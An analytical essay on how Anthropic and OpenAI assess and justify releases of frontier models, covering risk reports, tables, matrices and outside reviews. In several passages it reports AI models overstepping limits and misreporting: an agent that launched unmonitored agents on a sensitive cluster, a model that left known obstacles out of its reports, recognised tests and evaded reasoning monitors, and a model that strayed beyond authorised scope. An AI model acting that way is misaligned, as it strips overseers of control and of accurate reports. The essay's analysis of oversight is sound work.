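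In August, Anthropic judged that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. A threshold is a weak safeguard if the tests for it stop working as models approach it.

### How the August report arrived at "low"

Anthropic treats the risk from misalignment as a sum. For each kind of misalignment, it considers three factors:

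risk = probability × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that mitigations miss

The report covers three kinds of misalignment, including pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. Pervasive misalignment affects a model's behaviour in many situations, so tests should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in certain conditions and is easier to miss.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | Would mitigations prevent a catastrophe? |
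|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

The structure helps because critics can dispute one cell without rejecting the rest. But the entries are words rather than numbers, so readers can't multiply them. The rows also share the assumption that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The three rows are therefore less independent than they look.

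Anthropic's own argument implied a risk rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) links the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Raising the rating lets uncertainty affect the result, which is better than leaving it in an appendix. But the rating now combines the size of the risk with Anthropic's uncertainty about it, so "low" could mean a moderate risk that the company understands well or a tiny one that it understands poorly.

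On this hazard, Anthropic's report considers catastrophic harm from outside use less likely than harm from the company's own internal use. A model used internally to help build its successors could influence their training or the evidence about their safety, an opportunity it doesn't have with ordinary customers. Mowshowitz describes an incident in which an agent started other agents without monitoring, in a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff noticed when other people's jobs on the cluster disappeared.

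Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic uses it internally but does not plan to release it. This prevents misuse by customers but leaves the larger misalignment risk in place. Internal use therefore shouldn't automatically get the best safety score in a table of deployment options.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimates in the report that a given well-resourced group has a 1% to 10% chance of making a serious attempt at a new biological weapon, that an attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of succeeding, and that someone then has a 5% to 20% chance per decade of using the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying the lowest figures gives one in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the highest gives one in 500. Mowshowitz quotes totals of one in 20,000 and one in 50 per decade, which are ten times as large and consistent with there being about ten such groups.

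The top of that range is about 0.2% a year, 400 times the bottom, for an event that Anthropic expects to be at least ten times as damaging as COVID-19. Anthropic estimates that even a 1% annual chance of another COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and a 0.2% chance of something ten times worse would mean twice as much. Only part of this would be due to AI models, but "low" is still a questionable description. Mowshowitz thinks several of the input figures are too small, and objects to treating the high end of a range as a cautious estimate when the model behind it may be wrong.

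Residual risk also depends on whether mitigations are switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters ignored these chats for 11 months because they were labelled for internal use. Roughly 50,000 people took part. Anthropic's February assessment had described the filters as designed and rated the risk "very low". Its August assessment had to describe how the filters actually ran, and the rating was changed to "low", though Anthropic found no sign that the lapse had led to a weapon.

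### Benefits and costs in separate places

Anthropic concludes that its continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test, based on the benefits of being at the front of the field. In Mowshowitz's summary, the company points to its careful release of Mythos Preview, its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for state safety laws, its research on how models behave, and the information it publishes. Mowshowitz sees some merit in several of these points but says the company can't be objective about them. The February 2026 *Risk Report* had a similar section.

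Most of these benefits can't help anyone choose between deployment options, because they are the same under each one. For example, Anthropic would have supported the same laws whether it had offered Fable 5 to everyone or to 50 companies. The risk that Anthropic's progress makes its competitors move faster is also the same under each option, at least where that risk comes from developing the model rather than releasing it.

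Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (October 2026) gives more useful figures. It reports that cyberdefenders had used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. This benefit depends on who has access, as do the repairs in the flaw-finding example. To use the total in a comparison, Anthropic would need to divide it between vetted defenders and the general public, and estimate how many of the flaws older or rival models would have found anyway.

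The same document covers some of the drawbacks of safeguards. Davis, in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic admits that safeguards can block defenders and researchers as well as attackers. Verified users can get around some of the limits, but verification takes days or weeks and isn't yet available on every plan or platform. A reader can therefore find a risk rating, a benefit and a drawback for Anthropic's models, but only across two reports that were published two months apart and use different units.

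### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI divides a model's progress into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Its safeguards differ by stage. During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's behaviour, it depends mostly on isolated computing environments and monitoring. When employees use the model for practical work, the model may be able to reach the internet, company messages and code. OpenAI then puts more weight on alignment, system controls and live monitoring, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

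This account clearly explains why the same model needs a different assessment at each stage. However, it describes the gates in order, and at each one reviewers assess whether the protections are sufficient for the next stage. They could approve moving to that stage without asking whether a smaller step would bring most of the benefit.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two documents that inform the group, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. The group assesses the residual risk before making its recommendations. In November 2026, OpenAI used looser wording, writing that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

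OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. In September it said it was working on a framework to codify its practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines it published that month covered only reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, so they did not show how OpenAI would argue for a public release.

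OpenAI published unusually specific figures for monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, not to the company's total computing bill. If a developer spent $100 million on running models, and $60 million of that went to monitored models, monitoring would cost about $12 million. OpenAI also acknowledged that tighter security had caused significant costs and delays in its research.

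The cost of monitoring would fit easily into a consequence table. The table would also need an estimate of how much harm the monitoring prevents, which is much harder to produce. Without that estimate, a team can see how much it would save by monitoring less but can't weigh the savings against the added risk.

OpenAI has been more precise about how quickly it can stop a dangerous research run. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A central control can then stop the model's output within 35 seconds. If everything works, the process takes about an hour, nearly all of it spent sending and checking the alert. This excludes the time before the monitor flags anything, which could be much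 longer if a model has learned to hide what it is doing.

### Is the Preparedness Framework still in force?

In May 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, it announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that most of the document dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. OpenAI was still using the framework in mid-November, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra against its thresholds.

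Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found the model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and the "High" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI self-improvement, and released it to the public. Under the rule OpenAI described in 2024, it could deploy a model only if mitigations brought its rating down to "Medium". Since 2025, the ratings have described what a model can do without safeguards, and OpenAI must judge separately whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

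The new arrangement is arguably more accurate, because a filter doesn't make the underlying model less capable. But it also makes the published rating less informative about residual risk. GPT-6.2 Astra would be rated "Critical" with strong safeguards or with none, so readers have to look at the argument about safeguards to tell the two deployment options apart.

### Mythos Preview: partners first, then a public version

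In 2026 Anthropic faced almost the same choice as the developer of the flaw-finding model. Its model could help both attackers and defenders, and the company could withhold it, give it to partners, or release it publicly with its existing safeguards. Anthropic gave the model to partners and worked on better safeguards for a public version.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who received access |
|---|---|---|
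| April | Mythos Preview | Selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8, a less capable model | The public |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| By 10 June | Fable 5 | The public, with new safeguards |
| August | Model 2 | Anthropic's staff only |

Anthropic said it restricted access because no existing safeguards were sufficient. That reason rules out immediate public release, but it doesn't explain why giving partners access was better than giving it to nobody. The case for partner access has to rest on its benefits, such as letting defenders fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The announcement of 150 further organisations suggests that Anthropic thought the first group had gone well, but a larger programme also gives more people a chance to leak or misuse access.

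Mowshowitz describes how a few contractors exploited a weakness to obtain a key to Mythos Preview and used it without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the records of their conversations and judged the risk to be low. It could do this only because the model ran on servers it controlled.

Anthropic's formal risk documents explain little of its decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public. In its April assessment of misalignment, Anthropic rated the model's overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which is hardly a reason to withhold it. The main reason was the danger of cyberattacks, which is not one of the four threats in the Responsible Scaling Policy and so does not appear in the ratings for those threats. Anthropic restricts that policy to the most severe catastrophes and handles other dangers through separate rules, but Mowshowitz finds it odd to leave cyberattacks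 out of the core threats.

In the Opus 4.8 *System Card* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the model did not exceed the abilities of Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. This is good evidence that Opus 4.8 posed no entirely new danger, but weaker evidence that a public release was safe, because only selected partners could use Mythos Preview. A weaker model can cause more harm than a stronger one if far more people can use it. The case for public release therefore depends on the other tests and safeguards in the system card.

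Anthropic gave the public less information about Model 2. On a test of whether models could substitute for the company's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have kept it internal because it is specialised for research, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up. The next step depends on the reason, since better filters could eventually make a dangerous model suitable for release but would not address a concern about helping competitors.

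### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company found the model not good enough at staying within the scope users had authorised, or at telling them what kind of work it had done.

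This is stronger evidence that a gate works than any statement in a policy, because OpenAI gave up a flagship release during fierce competition when it stopped. GPT-2's staged release never led to a decision like this.

The first fault matters most when a model acts on its own, by changing files or sending messages. Instead of shelving the model, OpenAI could in principle have offered a version that answered questions but could not act, or limited the model to customers who would check its work. The reasons it gave do not rule out either design. OpenAI may have rejected these options because they would have been confusing to sell, or because a better model was only weeks away. Both reasons would be sensible and would belong in a comparison of options.

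OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. OpenAI reported that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. One of these weaknesses seems similar to a fault that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1.

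There may be a good explanation. GPT-6.1 could have been much worse on the same measure, or OpenAI could have added safeguards that made the fault less dangerous. To check, an outsider would need the scores of both the shelved GPT-6.1 and its replacement, along with the minimum OpenAI required. Comparing the replacement with GPT-6 Astra shows only that it is similar to a model already on sale, not that it meets the standard GPT-6.1 missed.

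### How a rival's release can change the rules

Both companies' rules take marginal risk into account. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

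OpenAI also uses the baseline at an earlier stage of its process. One of its five criteria for tracking a dangerous capability is that the risk should be "net new", so OpenAI could exclude a danger before anyone rates it if existing tools already create it to the same degree.

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy on managing the risks of its models. The previous policy committed it to reducing those risks to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations by itself. It argues that if a careful developer stopped, the least careful ones might set the pace.

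If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk while the absolute risk across the industry is high, it has to publish four extra pieces of analysis:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how far that comparison affected its risk assessment
- what benefits come from keeping its models available or developing more capable ones
- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

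If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small.

The second signature is useful because people outside the management team have to accept the argument. How useful it is depends on what counts as a "major role", which Anthropic's managers will probably be the first to judge. The policy also defines marginal risk in terms of dangers that other systems "unavoidably" pose. If a rival's release is six months away and regulators might still stop it, that danger isn't yet unavoidable, but a developer could easily assume too soon that it is.

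Some of Anthropic's promises depend on what its competitors do. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their standard, delaying until it can. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

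These promises don't cover the hardest case, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. The marginal-risk argument is most tempting in that case, and a joint decision would do the most good. Anthropic writes that it would still strongly consider pausing in cases its promises don't cover, but it has not committed to pausing.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Google DeepMind among nine developers whose policies use capability thresholds. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Such a condition can encourage rivals to improve their safeguards, but if every developer sets one, each can wait for the others to act first.

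### What regulators ask developers to explain

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the most direct duty to justify a release. A developer that follows the code may go ahead only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add mitigations or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, and then assess the risks again.

The developer explains the decision in a report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The developer has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins, and explain how it reached the decision, including any influence from outsiders. It also has to state the foreseeable conditions in which its justification would no longer hold. A developer might write that its justification fails if someone finds a reusable way past the filter. Such conditions are close to the stopping triggers that GPT-2's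 staged release lacked. The public may see only a summary.

The code calls for enough detail about the decision that an official could ask whether the developer chose the safest reasonable design, but the developer does not have to show that it did.

The code allows a lighter process for a "similarly safe or safer model", including an exemption from outside evaluation of the risk in question. The developer compares the new model with a reference model it knows well, usually one whose risks it has already assessed and accepted. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks or create materially different ways for harm to occur. The developer must also consider differences in safeguards and in what the model can do or access once deployed.

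That last condition would address the weakness in comparing a public Opus 4.8 with a restricted Mythos Preview, because equal or lower test scores would not be enough if wider access or weaker safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk. An error in the assessment of the reference model can still carry over to every model that relies on that assessment.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they review risk assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law leaves the choice of options and criteria to the developer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the California law and the EU code. Its processes apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal models that might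 circumvent oversight.

Smaller developers can start from a template by METR (2025), which draws mainly on the EU code but also on California's law. METR warns that it does not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

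## Whether the tables expose or hide trade-offs

A published table can open a release decision to criticism, or it can make the decision look careful after managers have already made it. An outsider can tell which by trying to use the table to list the options the developer rejected, reproduce the ranking, and find the judgement that would reverse the ranking if it were wrong.

The four-option table for the flaw-finding model exposes the trade-offs. It lists every option, anyone can recalculate the totals, and readers can see that the public service ranks first only if avoiding an incident is worth between 500 and 4,000 repairs. The estimates could still be badly wrong, but a critic can tell which one to dispute.

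Real documents do less well.

| Document | Rejected options | Can readers reproduce the result? | Can they find the judgement that would reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex hazard table, 2022 | None | Only the last step, from index to decision | Partly: the moves from 2B to 2C are decisive, but the table gives no evidence for them |
| OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | One, the shelved model | No | No: they would need its scores and the minimum OpenAI required |
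| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | A few, such as releasing Model 2 | No, because the factors are words | Partly: Anthropic names the assumption that models lack strong covert abilities |

Some of the missing trade-offs appear elsewhere. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described two of them in a public reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but made none generally available until June, and Amodei thinks it probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting. He also wrote that filters strict enough to stop nearly all dangerous biology requests block many legitimate ones too, and that competitors use this to win customers. Both points belong in a consequence table, but Amodei made them to defend the company's record, months after the release decision and without figures,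 so nobody can use them to check the ranking.

### What people notice when they see options together

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one.

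Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. People can judge the number of entries more easily when they have another dictionary to compare it with.

Most release gates resemble the condition in which people saw only one dictionary, because reviewers ask whether a single design is safe enough. "Two serious incidents a year" is probably as hard to judge alone as a dictionary's 10,000 entries, while an embarrassing reply to a journalist's question is as easy to judge as a torn cover. If reviewers also see that a partner programme would halve the incidents, they can compare the two figures.

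Comparison can also mislead. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argued that people who see options side by side overestimate how much small differences will matter to them later. Fable and Mythos differ by less than one percentage point on a scientific benchmark. Few scientists would notice that difference at work, but it looks like a reason to choose one over the other when the scores are side by side.

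Evidence that tables change choices comes from medicine. *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch, 2009) reports two randomised trials with American adults, one on heartburn (231 participants) and one on preventing heart disease (219 participants). Everyone saw real drug advertisements. One group also saw the usual page of small print, while the other saw a short table of benefits and side effects instead.

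| Result | Table | Small print |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that one heartburn drug was much more effective | 70% | 8% |
| Knew that the two drugs had similar side effects | 80% | 38% |
| Would choose the more effective drug if both were free | 68% | 31% |
| Correctly stated how much a statin lowers risk | 72% | 9% |

These effects are large, but the better heartburn drug had similar side effects and cost the same, so it dominated the other. The trial shows that a table helps people find a dominated option. It is weaker evidence about choices where the safer option is also less useful, which is the usual problem at a release gate.

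A release decision differs from a patient's choice in other ways too. Patients receive both the benefits and the side effects, but a developer earns the revenue while other people suffer many of the harms. Researchers with nothing to sell filled in the drug tables from clinical trials, whereas a developer fills in the table for its own product, mostly with forecasts. Its staff also know the subject far better than the participants knew heartburn drugs, so a clear layout may teach them less.

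### Grids that people misread and raters who disagree

The evidence for risk matrices is less favourable, even leaving aside the mathematical faults that Cox found. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments on flood risks. In the first, 1,426 people in the UK saw one of three grids or a short paragraph, then answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks. People who saw the standard grid averaged 7.6 correct answers and those who read the paragraph averaged 7.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The only format that did significantly better than the paragraph was a grid whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, with an average of just 7.75.

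Each level of likelihood in these grids was about five times the one below it, and people tended to lose track of this. In the second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, some saw levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times greater than the last. The second set of labels raised the average from 7.6 to 10.4. In a paragraph with a separate key instead of a grid, it raised the average from 7.2 to 10.9, so the labels helped readers more than the grid did.

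The labels matter when a developer compares mitigations. Suppose one filter lowers a hazard from the top level to the next, and another lowers a different hazard from the second-lowest level to the lowest. On a grid labelled 1 to 5, both filters improve the rating by one. With the labels that run from 1 to 625, the first filter lowers the rating from 625 to 125 and the second from 5 to 1, so the first removes 125 times as much risk. Readers can't see such a difference in the Codex index, which uses letters for likelihood.

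Participants also slightly preferred reducing a flood's impact to reducing its likelihood when both options cost the same and each moved the risk by one cell. None of the formats changed this preference. It may be reasonable for people who especially fear disasters, but it means a mitigation's appeal can depend on whether the team classifies it as reducing impact or likelihood.

Sutherland and colleagues tested members of the public on one or two invented risks at a time, and few of the participants had used a matrix before. A release team would have more practice but a harder task.

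Specialists have trouble with grids as well. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013), Ball and Watt report that different assessors gave vastly different ratings to the same hazards of public leisure activities. The ratings remained scattered after long reflection, and Ball and Watt attribute much of the disagreement to the assessors' beliefs and world views. A company that publishes "2C" gives the result of one team's discussion, and readers can't tell whether half the team argued for 2B, which would have stopped the release.

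The layout of a consequence table can shift the weights too. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, found that people gave a goal more total weight when the researchers divided it into several detailed criteria. A team that lists "break-ins", "fraud" and "stolen data" separately, but has only one column for benefits, may give safety more weight than it would with a single safety column, and may not realise that the layout is the reason.

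### How to steer a table without a false number

Ziosi and colleagues point out that the planning stage determines which impacts an assessment emphasises, whom the organisation consults and how it measures success. Whoever controls that stage can strongly influence which option wins. The flaw-finding model illustrates each method. As before, holding the model back leads to no incidents and no repairs, giving vetted partners access leads to one incident and 6,000 repairs, offering a public service leads to two incidents and 10,000 repairs, and releasing downloadable weights leads to six incidents and 12,000 repairs.

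| What the team controls | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Criteria | Give every column equal weight, then split repairs into five columns with the same pattern. Downloadable weights now win. Splitting incidents into four instead makes holding win. |
| Categories | Call anything up to two incidents "low". The public service now looks as safe as holding. With the boundary at one incident, it would be "medium". |
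| Baseline | Assume that rivals will publish equivalent weights. Downloadable weights then add no incidents instead of six. |
| Alternatives | Leave out vetted partners. Managers who would give up 4,500 repairs to avoid an incident prefer that option, but without it they choose the public service. |
| Mitigation scores | Assume that filters stop two-thirds of the six incidents, leaving two. If they stop only one-third, four remain, and the public service exceeds a limit of three. |

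Every cell in these tables could be an honest estimate. Several of the changes could also be innocent, since a team has to draw its category boundaries somewhere and can't list every possible design. A reader who sees only the final table can't tell whether the team chose a boundary for good reasons or because it gave the result they wanted. Knowing when the team drew the boundary helps, because one set before the tests can't have been fitted to their results.

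Mitigation scores are probably the easiest to abuse, because a developer can change the conclusion with one optimistic figure that outsiders cannot test. A missing alternative is easier to spot, because anyone who knows the field can ask why the table leaves out a partner programme.

A report can hide a trade-off through its length as well as by leaving it out. Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That is far more than most companies have published about their risks, and it gives specialists plenty to examine, but a journalist or legislator with only an hour may not reach the assumption on which the rating depends.

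### METR's three reviews of Anthropic

In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed the misalignment section of one of Anthropic's risk reports, in which Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe "low". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

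When two people rate a release as low risk for different reasons, their reasons matter more than their agreement. If the risk is low because safeguards work, the rating might also apply to a somewhat more capable model. If it is low because the model can't do much harm, the rating stops applying when models become more capable, as developers intend each new one to be. The two people can therefore support the same release today and disagree completely about the next one, and a table that shows only "low" hides this.

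Jurkovic and colleagues lowered their opinion of Anthropic's monitoring because of examples that the public never saw. An outsider who read everything Anthropic had published would therefore have thought too highly of that safeguard. The published report failed the test of reproducibility here, and more careful reading could not have fixed that.

In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much wider access. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had concluded in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of progress. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated from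 internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. The data ran to late October, so some of the acceleration may have come after July.

Again, both sides accepted the word "low" but disagreed about a threshold, which can determine which rules apply to a model regardless of its overall rating.

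METR had been more critical of the previous report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was "very low", though the claim could still have been true. METR did not find in any of the three reviews that Anthropic had released something it should have held back. But none of the reviews compared deployment options, so they can't show whether a narrower release would have been better.

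### SaferAI's scores and the risks nobody lists

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit SaferAI, scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, although nobody has shown that one company could do all of this at once.

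Several of the low scores concern information outsiders need to test a decision. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. If a company doesn't say how much risk is too much, readers can't work out what evidence would have changed its decision. Most policies also use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Several companies measure their risk against their competitors', which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards fall across the industry.

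The researchers acknowledge that their scores have limits. They rated what companies had written, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. They looked for commitments without judging how good those commitments were, and another team might have given different scores. Some companies, including Anthropic, have also changed their policies since. However, SaferAI published a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can find the exact score to dispute, which few of the policies allow their own readers to do.

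Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already identified. Their policies concentrate on a few set categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and new technologies at Arizona State University, defines risk as a threat to something people value, including dignity and trust as well as health and money. He argues that organisations neglect "orphan risks", which are hard to measure and which nobody is responsible for managing. Much of what the companies' categories miss is of this kind. Possible examples are lost programming jobs, which had no obvious severity category in the Codex analysis, and emotional dependence on chatbots.

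Leaving a risk out of a table can favour one option over another. Dependence on a chatbot grows with the number of users, so a table that omits it favours a public service over a trial with 50 firms. A company can fairly reply that a short list gets more attention than a long one, and that it handles other harms through separate policies. A table with 60 criteria would be almost useless for making a decision. But a harm belongs in the table if it differs greatly between the options, even if the only possible entry is "more" or "less".

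### Remedies and where they stop working

The simplest remedy is for developers to publish the options they rejected, with a sentence on why they rejected each one. OpenAI could have said whether it considered a version of GPT-6.1 Astra that could answer questions but not act. A developer can still list alternatives nobody would choose, such as releasing the weights with no safeguards. Letting an outside reviewer add one option of its own would make this harder.

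A sensitivity test shows how far an estimate or a weight has to move before the best option changes. For the flaw-finding model, one line is enough: "The public service is the best option if avoiding an incident is worth between 500 and 4,000 repairs." Teams often vary one input at a time, which can miss a reversal that occurs only when several inputs change together.

| Estimates for the public service | Extra repairs over partners | Value of extra incidents, in repairs | Winner |
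|---|---|---|---|
| 2 incidents, 10,000 repairs | 4,000 | 3,000 | Public service |
| 2.3 incidents, 10,000 repairs | 4,000 | 3,900 | Public service |
| 2 incidents, 9,500 repairs | 3,500 | 3,000 | Public service |
| 2.3 incidents, 9,500 repairs | 3,500 | 3,900 | Vetted partners |

The public service survives either change alone but not both together. And no sensitivity test can vary a criterion that the team left out.

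Another safeguard is to have engineers estimate the incidents and repairs, and have people with no stake in the launch decide how to weigh them against each other. Food-safety assessors in Europe already work roughly like this. This separation stops the product team from adjusting the weights until its favourite option wins, but the estimates also involve value judgements. Somebody has to decide whether an attack that fails at the last step counts as an incident, and that person may well work for the product team.

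Outside review can catch these choices, as METR's did, if the reviewer is independent. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that developers currently choose their own reviewers, which experts consider a problem. METR takes no payment for its reviews, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and rules out those who own shares in the company. Anthropic's August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, even though Claude is the model family being assessed. Claude may well find mistakes, but its approval shouldn't count as independent.

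A deeper objection is that reviewers may have too little to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" safety is premature. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Without agreed rules like those accountants use to check a company's accounts, a reviewer of AI risk mostly adds a second expert opinion. That opinion has value, but readers must take both judgements on trust. Cotra proposes publishing the evidence itself so that a field of researchers can develop standards from it.

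Dated revisions let readers see when a judgement changed and why. METR (2026) did this with its review of the February report, publishing the original and updated versions together and explaining the differences in an appendix. Anthropic's August report has a section on changes to its policy, including new thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell this from sensible adaptation without a record of changes.

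A record of changes doesn't prevent them, though. Mowshowitz's main complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is that Anthropic can rewrite its policy at any time, so outsiders ultimately have to trust the company. A developer that wanted to bind itself would need to give someone else a veto over changes, or at least announce them long enough before a release for critics to respond.

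### Secrets that affect the ranking

Full disclosure would sometimes cause the harm that the assessment is meant to prevent. Anthropic's reasons for keeping evidence private are that it might help malicious actors or be commercially sensitive, as details of computing and training are. The security argument is strong for a prompt that defeats a filter but much weaker for a test score or a risk threshold, which would rarely help an attacker.

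Commercial and safety reasons for withholding details can be hard to separate. Anthropic removed a great deal from METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially valuable and would also show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk METR was worried about. That may be true, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive counted for more.

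The terms of review have changed quickly. Anthropic could veto publication of the October review or remove any passage, though it did neither. It could remove non-public information from the November review, but METR could disclose the removals and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Under an arrangement announced in October, six METR employees have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. CNA reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk and can require only narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

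A statement about redactions is probably the most useful of these terms, because it adds almost no security risk. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that no hidden information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers still have to trust METR, but they know where the public evidence is enough to judge by.

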